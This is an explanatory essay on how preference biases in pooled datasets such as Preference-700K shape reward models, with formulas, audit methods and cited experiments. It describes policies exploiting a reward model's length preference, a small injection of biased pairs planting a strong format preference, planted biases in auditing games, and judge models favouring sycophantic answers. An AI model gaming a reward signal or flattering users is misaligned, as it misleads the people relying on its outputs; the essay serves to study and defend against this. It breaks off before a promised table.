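# Handling dataset-level preference bias when training reward models

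## Reward models, pooled preference data and what counts as bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training a language model that only continues text to give answers people like. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Having people judge every answer the model produces during training would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons and use its scores in place of the annotators' judgments.

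Most teams outside the large companies don't collect enough comparisons of their own, so they pool public datasets. These datasets differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers, the annotators and the labelling rules. Each has systematic biases, such as favouring long answers, and a reward model trained on the pool learns them along with what the annotators actually valued.

### From comparisons to a score

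A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model. The base model's last layer turns internal features into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear head, which turns the same features into a single number. Dong and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and trained it for one pass over their data.

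Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that the annotator chose and the answer y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

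Here r is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid σ turns a score difference into a probability. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), so it is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

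The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. More importantly, the loss has no term for why an answer was chosen. The model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, whether that feature is factual accuracy or the number of bullet points.

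Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call a feature a "shortcut" if it predicts the training labels without reflecting what people wanted. One of their examples is a question about whether AI developers should put transparency ahead of profit. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model scored a long reply that opened with emphatic agreement above a one-sentence reply that weighed transparency against usability and cost, although the label favoured the shorter reply. A model that relies on a shortcut can be accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the shortcut still predicts the labels, but fail on pairs where it doesn't.

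### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy, the language model that developers want to improve, writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This can help a lot even when n is small. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) picked the best of four answers this way and raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, from 28.5 to 39.3.

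Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and η sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for a choice among 405 answers and about 10 for a choice among 60,000.

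Push either method far enough and the reward score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is over-optimisation. The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans, had it label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxy and watched the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

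R(d) = d (α − βd)

with α and β depending on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and past d = α/β the selected answers are worse than those of the untouched policy. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. More preference data raised the gold score and reduced the damage, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

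In the model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) develop in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the policy is allowed. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form closely. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, so collecting more pairs is an inefficient way to prevent over-optimisation, and the content of the pairs matters more.

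### What goes into a pool

Preference-700K, a public collection from Dong and colleagues, is a typical mixed preference dataset. Zhang and colleagues list its eight sources, Ye and colleagues give the pair count for each, and Dong and colleagues give the annotators and the number of prompts. The pair counts add up to about 796,000, more than the 700,000 in the collection's name, so the shares below are approximate.

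| Source | Main content | Labels from | Prompts | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | GPT-4 | 63,591 | 340,025 | 43% |
| UltraInteract | Complex reasoning | GPT-4 | 76,086 | 161,927 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an early Claude model | People | 115,092 | 115,396 | 14% |
| SHP | Reddit questions and comments | Reddit users | 31,003 | 93,301 | 12% |
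| HelpSteer | General instructions | People | 8,592 | 37,131 | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety and helpfulness | People | 6,975 | 26,874 | 3% |
| Distilabel-Capybara | Multi-turn dialogue | GPT-4 | 14,740 | 14,811 | 2% |
| Distilabel-Orca | General instructions | GPT-4 | 6,791 | 6,926 | 1% |

GPT-4 supplied about two thirds of these "human preferences", which reflects a deliberate shift in the field. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), first-generation datasets such as HH-RLHF suffered from weak answer generators and loosely supervised crowd workers, and UltraFeedback then replaced the annotators with a strong language model. A pool like this one contains both kinds of data.

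Nobody chose the shares in the last column. They follow from the arithmetic of averaging one loss over all pairs, which Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, write out by source. If source i holds |Dᵢ| of the |D| pairs, then

loss on the pool = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × average loss on source i

Each source gets a weight equal to its share. In the table, UltraFeedback counts 49 times as much as Distilabel-Orca. If GPT-4 had one labelling habit in the first and the opposite habit in the second, the model would learn the first. (Algorithms can choose these weights instead, but plain pooling is the default.)

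The number of pairs a source contributes depends partly on how its answers are turned into comparisons. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and Dong and colleagues included every comparison among them except ties, which yields more than five pairs per prompt. HH-RLHF has about one pair per prompt. UltraFeedback therefore supplies a fifth of the prompts but over two fifths of the loss, while HH-RLHF, with nearly twice as many prompts, has a third of UltraFeedback's weight. A source's influence also depends on how hard its pairs are. Zeng and colleagues note that hard examples produce larger gradients, as the Bradley-Terry loss implies, so a source that contradicts the rest affects training more per pair than one that agrees with them.

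Researchers still pool preference datasets. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a pool of about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, with about half of those pairs used to train a reward model. One of the four sources, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, is itself a pool. Pooled datasets can also overlap heavily. The data catalogue in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) lists UltraFeedback and a binarized version of it as separate entries, and together they make up 22,142 of the 24,806 pairs (89%) in one held-out partition. A skew in UltraFeedback's preferences would enter such a collection twice.

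### Bias is not noise

A dataset-level preference bias is a consistent tendency, across a whole data source, for the labels to favour a feature other than answer quality. In SHP, for instance, the preferred comments are on average about twice as long as the rejected ones, so the labels may be biased towards length.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a careless process flips 25% of the labels at random. A's share of the labels becomes

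0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

A still wins, though the score gap that a Bradley-Terry model would fit shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. In general, if a fraction f of labels flips at random, A's lead over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so A stays ahead as long as f is below one half.

In a closer pair, 60% prefer A, and B is the longer answer. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels leaves A with 55%. If annotators instead simply pick the longer answer in a quarter of cases, A's share falls to 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 and the ordering reverses. This changes only 15% of the labels, but it does more harm than the random flips because every change favors B. For the pair where 80% prefer A, length would have to decide more than 37.5% of the labels to reverse the ordering. A moderate bias in one direction therefore mainly reverses close comparisons, which are also where a reward model is most needed.

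Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of random label noise but doesn't remove systematic bias. Aouad and colleagues proved that their scaling law keeps its form when labels are random draws from a Bradley-Terry model, with noise affecting only the constant in the guaranteed gain. Their construction scores each answer by the fraction of comparisons it wins, and with enough comparisons the answer it selects is nearly as good as the best one available. The proof assumes that labels depend only on true quality and chance. If answer length also affects the labels, the win fractions still converge, but to the wrong values.

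Real datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same pair, so this averaging happens across pairs that share features. Randomly flipped labels have no feature in common, so they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a preference for longer responses recurs across all of them, and the model can learn it as a rule.

Random label noise can still make a reward model worse. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, cite estimates that 20 to 30% of human preference labels are noise. When they flipped 25% of the labels in a training set of 20,000 pairs, over-optimisation got worse for most of the reward models they tried. Even if noise preserves the correct ordering of responses on average, a reward model trained on limited data can get many particular comparisons wrong, and optimising a policy against it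 will exploit those errors. The experiment tests only random error, so doing well on it doesn't show that a method can handle systematic bias. Yang and colleagues also warn that synthetic flips may not resemble the errors in real data.

### Bias is not disagreement either

People also differ for good reasons. Suppose 80% of one group prefer A and 80% of another prefer B. If the first group supplies 60% of the labels, A wins 56% of the pooled labels; if it supplies 40%, A wins 44%. Neither group has made a mistake, yet the reward model has to produce one ordering for everybody, and that ordering depends on which group supplied more labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, drawing on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, note that pooling labels this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average standing across voters and can give counter-intuitive results. It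 would be wrong to treat the minority's labels as errors. The sensible response is to identify the groups and model them, or to decide openly whose preferences should count.

Disagreement can still end up looking like a systematic bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the replies. Their specialised questions get answers full of jargon, which the experts like. A reward model trained without information about who is judging may learn to reward the jargon itself, even in answers to lay readers.

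Across whole datasets, it is hard to distinguish labelling artefacts from participants' real preferences using the labels alone. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of five preference sources and found that training on one often lowered accuracy on the others. They describe a reward model's score as a part shared by all the datasets plus a drift specific to each. This decomposition is useful, but the drift term includes both labelling artefacts and real preferences. Whether a source's preferences count as bias depends on whom the finished model is meant to serve, so it can't be determined from statistics of the pooled data.

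### A shortcut can carry real information

Length is the standard example of a shortcut, but it is also partly a sign of quality, because a complete answer usually needs more words than a partial one. Zhang and colleagues instructed their labelling judge, OpenAI's o3 model, to reward comprehensiveness and penalise verbosity, with more weight on comprehensiveness. The right balance also varies with the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model quality as a curve that peaks at a certain level of conciseness, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so no single correction for length can be right for both.

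Suppose careful judges with plenty of time would pick the longer answer in 58% of pairs, because it more often covers the question, while the labels in a dataset favour it in 70%. The bias is the 12-point difference. A correction that removed all effect of length on the reward would remove those 12 points, but also the 8 points above chance by which length predicts a better answer. The 58% can't be read from the dataset. Estimating it requires better labels, or comparisons that vary length while keeping content fixed.

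## Auditing a mixed dataset before training

Developers can find many dataset-level biases by counting, before they train anything. The procedure has four steps:

1. Tag every pair with its source, and keep the tag through merging and shuffling.
2. Measure each feature of interest in both answers, and count how often it appears in the chosen answer and in the rejected one.
3. Correlate the difference between the two answers with the label, for each source and for the whole pool.
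4. Compare the sources, and note any feature that goes with winning in one and losing in another.

### Tagging the pairs

Tagging pairs with only the dataset's name is often too coarse. Skywork Reward Preference 80K is itself a pool, so its pairs need the names of the original datasets. The model that wrote the answers matters too. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the preferred answers were generally shorter than the rejected ones in the data for Microsoft's Phi-3 and longer in the data for Llama 3. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models picked up on which model had written an answer, and even on which recruitment wave an annotator came from, so this information is worth keeping where a dataset provides it.

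### Counting features in chosen and rejected answers

Length is the easiest feature to count. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked how often the longer answer was the chosen one in three datasets. It was chosen 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people judged answers to questions, 59.6% in Stack, where Stack Exchange upvotes decided the label, and 63.1% in RLCD, a synthetic dialogue set. RLCD's creators prompted a model for a good answer and a bad one and labelled them accordingly, without anyone comparing the two. The strongest length bias of the three therefore came from the way the answers were generated.

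*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to formatting. Its four datasets include the Preference-700K pool described above and LMSYS-Arena, which records votes by users of a public website for comparing chatbots. In each cell below, the first figure is for chosen answers and the second for rejected ones.

| Dataset | Labels from | Mean words | With a list | With bold text | With an exclamation mark |
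|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-700K | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.4% / 15.9% |
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 18.5% / 15.8% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
| UltraFeedback (binarized) | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 22.5% / 24.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers this kind of formatting more strongly than people do. Their evidence comes mostly from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares the answers of 258 models with GPT-4's own, so some of the gap may reflect how GPT-4 writes rather than how it judges. The gaps are smaller in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately there, and the average score determined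 the label. If so, the method of turning judgments into labels matters as much as the choice of labeller.

Percentages like these can make a feature look less informative than it is. A pair in which both answers contain a list, or neither does, teaches a reward model little about lists. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, and c the share in which only the rejected answer has it. The gap between the two percentages in the table is b − c, but the feature's win rate, when only one answer has it, is

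win rate = b / (b + c)

For lists in Preference-700K, the gap is 4.2 points. If no pair had lists in both answers, b would be 15.0%, c would be 10.8%, and the win rate would be 58%. Any overlap lowers b and c by the same amount, which raises the win rate, so 58% is a minimum. The same calculation for bold text gives minimums of 63% in LMSYS-Arena and 72% in AlpacaEval.

A contingency table counts the pairs in which both answers, one answer or neither has a feature, and it gives the exact win rate. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such tables in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* from 2,500 Skywork pairs for five features: length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They defined each feature so that a program could extract it, using, for example, a token count for length and a yes-or-no test for list formatting. Several features were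 noticeably unbalanced. Annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

It takes about 500 pairs in which the answers differ on jargon to distinguish the 54.4% jargon figure from an even split at the 95% confidence level. Rare features need larger samples. A random sample of 2,500 pairs from Preference-700K would contain at most about 100 in which only one answer has bold text, and with so few, a win rate below about 60% could be due to chance. A script can count lists and bold text across the whole pool, so sampling makes sense only for features that a person or a language model has to label.

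### Correlating features with labels

Token counts don't fit into a yes-or-no table, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also used the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the variables takes only two values. Across all pairs, it correlates the feature's value in answer 1 minus its value in answer 2 with a label that is 1 if answer 1 won and 0 if it lost. The order of the answers has to be randomized because most datasets store the chosen answer first, which would make every label 1.

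For a yes-or-no feature, the correlation follows from the same two shares:

correlation = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A feature with a 65.5% win rate has a correlation of 0.14 if the answers differ on it in 20% of pairs, but only 0.04 if they differ in 2%. A low correlation can therefore mean that a feature hardly matters or that it is rare, so an audit should report the win rate alongside the correlation.

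Features also travel together. Answers with lists tend to be longer, for instance, so part of the apparent preference for lists may really be a preference for length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, handle this with a logistic regression:

P(answer 1 wins) = σ( α + β · feature difference + γ · word-count difference )

Here β measures the association between the feature and winning among answers that differ equally in length. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested features more directly by having people judge pairs rewritten so that mainly one feature changed. The correlation with people's choices was substantially higher for structure and lower for jargon than in the original Skywork pairs, and it barely changed for the other three features. Some of the apparent preference for jargon in the original data was probably due to other features of the jargon-heavy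 answers.

Controls like these can't separate a feature from quality. In the pairs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the better one 99.3% of the time because of how the researchers generated them. Human judges picked the better answer 66.9% of the time, but counting their choices couldn't show whether they were responding to quality or to length. The researchers then had annotators judge the pairs again with the length difference reversed, but they note that even this doesn't isolate length bias, since rewriting an answer to a target length may also change its quality.

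A separate measure of quality is more helpful for judging whether a preference for length is bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between answers to clinical questions with scores on a safety rubric. The preferred answers were systematically longer, yet preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of the rubric. In that domain, a developer has good reason to treat at least part of the preference for length as bias.

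### Comparing the sources

Pooling datasets can hide biases that point in opposite directions. In the table above, exclamation marks are 2.7 points more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones in LMSYS-Arena, but 1.5 points less common in UltraFeedback. An audit of only the merged data would find a gap of less than half a point. The same can happen inside a single dataset. In the data for *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), chosen and rejected answers have about the same length on average, but in the pairs for the AI professor persona, the chosen answers are clearly longer.

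Movva and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, covering seven preference datasets. They had a language model compare the answers in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset and mark which showed more of each feature, using the same features throughout. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting were generally preferred across the datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMSYS-Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMSYS-Arena users liked an informal tone, while annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, disliked it.

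The conflict over refusals is more serious. In LMSYS-Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and the refused requests were often toxic. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Averaging the two sources wouldn't produce a sensible policy on refusals, so the developer has to decide which one to follow.

Some features never differ between the two answers in a pair, so the dataset can't show any preference about them. Movva and colleagues checked which features vary before looking at the labels. In PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models, the two answers mostly differ in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers per prompt, they differ more in content and values. Developers can run this check before paying for labels.

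### Comparing datasets by training on them

Another way to compare sources is to train a reward model on each one and test it on all of them. Zeng and colleagues did an early version of this in 2023 with five sources: summaries, WebGPT, the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, and OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on each source and found that training on one often lowered accuracy on others. The clearest split was on the harmlessness pairs, where training on harmlessness moved the gap between chosen and rejected scores in a different direction from training on any of the other four sources. Helpfulness was one of those four, so the two halves of HH-RLHF need separate tags.

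This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because 1.4 billion parameters is very small by current standards and Zeng and colleagues themselves found that larger models cope better with diverse preferences. Poor transfer also doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups of annotators disagree, since a model trained only on summaries may do badly on conversations even if both groups have the same preferences.

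Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS-Arena and SafeRLHF using models of up to seven billion parameters. More data did not reliably help on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Models trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback led on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy on held-out pairs. The models' confidence fell fastest on HH-RLHF and LMSYS-Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with.

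An existing reward model can also be used to check labels pair by pair. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used FsfairX, a reward model trained by Dong and colleagues, to rescore both answers in every pair from five open preference datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX agreed with the label in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. Most score differences in HelpSteer were close to zero, so many of its pairs may contain two answers of similar quality.

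This does not mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong. FsfairX was trained on Preference-700K, which includes UltraFeedback, so it is hardly an independent check on that dataset. It also shares the biases an audit is meant to find. When Zhang and colleagues gave it pairs that differed only in bold text, it chose the bold version 95.5% of the time. A label that correctly favours a plain answer over a heavily formatted one could therefore show up as an error. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, but that helps only if the second model has different biases. Rescoring is a good way to find pairs for a person to read, but I would not let it overrule labels automatically.

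Djuhera and colleagues also trained language models directly on each dataset, without a separate reward model. A Llama model that averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks before this training reached 54.0 with TuluDPO, 52.1 with ORPO, 51.4 with UltraFeedback, 50.4 with HelpSteer and 50.2 with Code-Preference-Pairs. TuluDPO is by far the largest of the five, so the scores don't cleanly rank the datasets by quality per pair. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they are a poor guide to bias.

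### How little biased data it takes

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it is unsafe to audit only the large sources in a mixed dataset. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs that had a clear difference in score, and removed those containing the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then generated new answers containing that format, made a copy of each without it, and added these pairs with the formatted version labelled as preferred. They trained each reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass over the data, then tested it on 200 pairs whose answers differed only in format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

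| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Adding at most about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the data, shifted the preference for lists by 20 points. This small but consistent signal created a strong new preference, whereas randomly flipping 30% of labels did limited damage to accuracy in Shen and colleagues' tests.

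The design is close to a worst case because each added pair differed only in formatting, so the model could learn nothing else from it. The rest of the data also contained no examples showing the opposite preference. Pairs from a real source that favors lists would differ in other ways too, and other sources might counteract the preference. Still, the smallest source in Preference-700K, Distilabel-Orca, makes up 0.9% of the pairs, more than the 0.7% that raised the preference for bold text to 88%.

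A source like this would not stand out in a pooled count. If 0.7% of pairs always favoured lists, the overall gap between chosen and rejected answers would grow by only about 0.7 points, compared with the 4.2 points already present in Preference-700K. A separate table for the source would show a 100% win rate for lists. Every source, however small, needs its own table, and pairs that differ only in formatting are worth checking by hand.

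### What an audit misses

Counting can only find features that someone thought to count, but several methods now propose features automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can expose annotator biases. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) has a language model propose features, then fits a linear model to the preference labels using those features. The strongest positive predictor in HH-RLHF was educational content. In SHP it was a tone of surprise, which few people would have thought to check.

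Movva and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words after reading pairs where it is strong, and a second language model checks the description on other pairs. On average, the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, leaving unexplained about a third of what such a model can learn from the labels. The researchers excluded mathematics and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

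When applied to Community Alignment, the method showed that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic probably doesn't explain the drop. Judging from the examples, sustainability seems to have been irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to questions about it.

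Biases that depend on a combination of features are even harder to detect. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces a list of 52 reward-model biases from auditing games, exercises in which investigators try to uncover a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. One of them is a preference for answers that mention a colour, but only when the answer is in Spanish. If 2% of the relevant pairs were in Spanish, and the answer with the colour won 80% of those and half of the rest, its overall win rate would be 50.6%. Testing every combination is impractical. Twenty features make 190 two-way combinations, or 1,520 tests across eight sources, and about 76 of those would look significant at the 5% level by chance. It makes more sense to split the data by a few attributes chosen in advance, such as language, type of task and the model that wrote the answers, and to confirm anything suspicious on fresh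 pairs.

Some biases come from the base model rather than the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in how reward models score words about agency and words about communion, or connection with others, to their base models. More preference data narrowed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A feature can also influence the scores even when it is balanced in the data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

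## Measuring what the reward model has learned

An audit gives the win rate of each feature in the data. Training can turn a modest win rate into a strong preference, so developers also need to test the finished model.

### How a mild tilt becomes a strong preference

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs in a dataset, and length is the only feature the reward model can use. The model then gives the longer answer the same lead, g, in every pair, and its average loss is

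−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

The loss is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, so the best lead for the longer answer is g = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The model then gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, which matches how often it wins in the labels. But the model also ranks the longer answer first every time, so best-of-n sampling with it would pick the longest answer. The correlation between being longer and winning is 0.2 in the labels and 1 in the model's rankings.

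A real reward model also uses content. If content and length are independent evidence, their log-odds add. So if length favours the longer answer by 60 to 40, the model ranks that answer higher even when content favours the shorter one, as long as content does so by less than 60 to 40.

The lead can also grow beyond anything in the training data. Suppose 0.405 is the lead for a typical difference of 50 words, and the score rises linearly with length. An answer with 300 extra words then leads by 2.43, which gives it a 92% chance of being preferred. The annotators may never have compared answers that differ this much in length, but a policy can easily produce them during training.

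Singhal and colleagues measured this amplification in 2023 with reward models built on Llama-7B. They sampled eight answers per prompt and correlated answer length with reward.

| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer responses, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. That reward model was also the least accurate, so it had probably learned little besides length, like the model in the example.

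The same team tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model ranked correctly with confidence, and the shorter one in pairs it ranked wrongly with confidence. Policies trained with the reward model then exploited its preference for length. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

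### Why held-out accuracy misses the bias

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs held out from the same mixture. The length-only model scores 60% on these pairs, as it did in training, because the longer answer wins 60% of them too. A model that judges content and is right 60% of the time would get the same score, so this check can't distinguish the two.

Held-out accuracy can favour the more biased of two reward models. Suppose the longer answer won in 60% of held-out pairs. Model A ignores length and gets 70% of pairs right, whichever answer is longer. Model B favours longer answers, and gets 90% right when the longer answer won but only 45% when the shorter one did. B's held-out accuracy is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 45 = 72%, which is higher than A's. On pairs where the shorter answer is always better, A still scores 70% and B scores 45%.

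Reporting held-out accuracy separately for pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one would show whether a reward model favors length, and it requires no new labels. But this method only detects biases that someone has thought to check for, and the held-out labels have the same bias as the training labels. If annotators picked some answers only because they were longer, an unbiased model will be marked wrong on those pairs. A better test uses pairs that differ in only one feature, or pairs with a right answer that doesn't depend on the annotators' taste.

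### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for the five features in their audit. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature (more jargon, say), and then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left the original aside. Any rewriting changes small things besides the target feature, and this way both answers in the pair have gone through it. They made pairs for 100 queries per feature, collected three human judgments on each, and computed two rates:

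- skew: the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the version with more of the feature the higher score
- conflict rate: the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of the human judges choose different versions

(Their own name for the conflict rate is "miscalibration", but it is not the calibration error defined below.)

The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork pairs. On average, they chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they went against the human majority 39.4% of the time.

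A model's skew towards a feature means little unless it is compared with how often people prefer that feature. People liked the structured versions about as often as the models did, and the conflict rate for structure was only about 15%, so the 89.5% skew isn't evidence of bias. Length is different, because people chose the verbose version only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the models' skew was 47.5% and the human figure was 20.9%, so a skew below 50% can still be a bias towards the feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

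The conflict rate is less certain than the skew because the human judges often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote. Three people voting at random between two answers would average 75%, or a little less if they could also call a tie. The judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so much of the conflict on those features may come from majorities that would change with three different judges. The result for vagueness is more convincing because agreement was 85.7% and the models went against the majority in more than half of the pairs.

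The team also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These language models chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All three are now old, but preference datasets still contain many labels from judges of that generation or earlier.

A reward model can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a verbose correct one of about 477. A model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. An older model built on DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference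 for length, did worse, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a verbose correct one. The paper also found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, unit tests and known solutions determined which answers were right.

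GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The table shows invented accuracies for one reward model.

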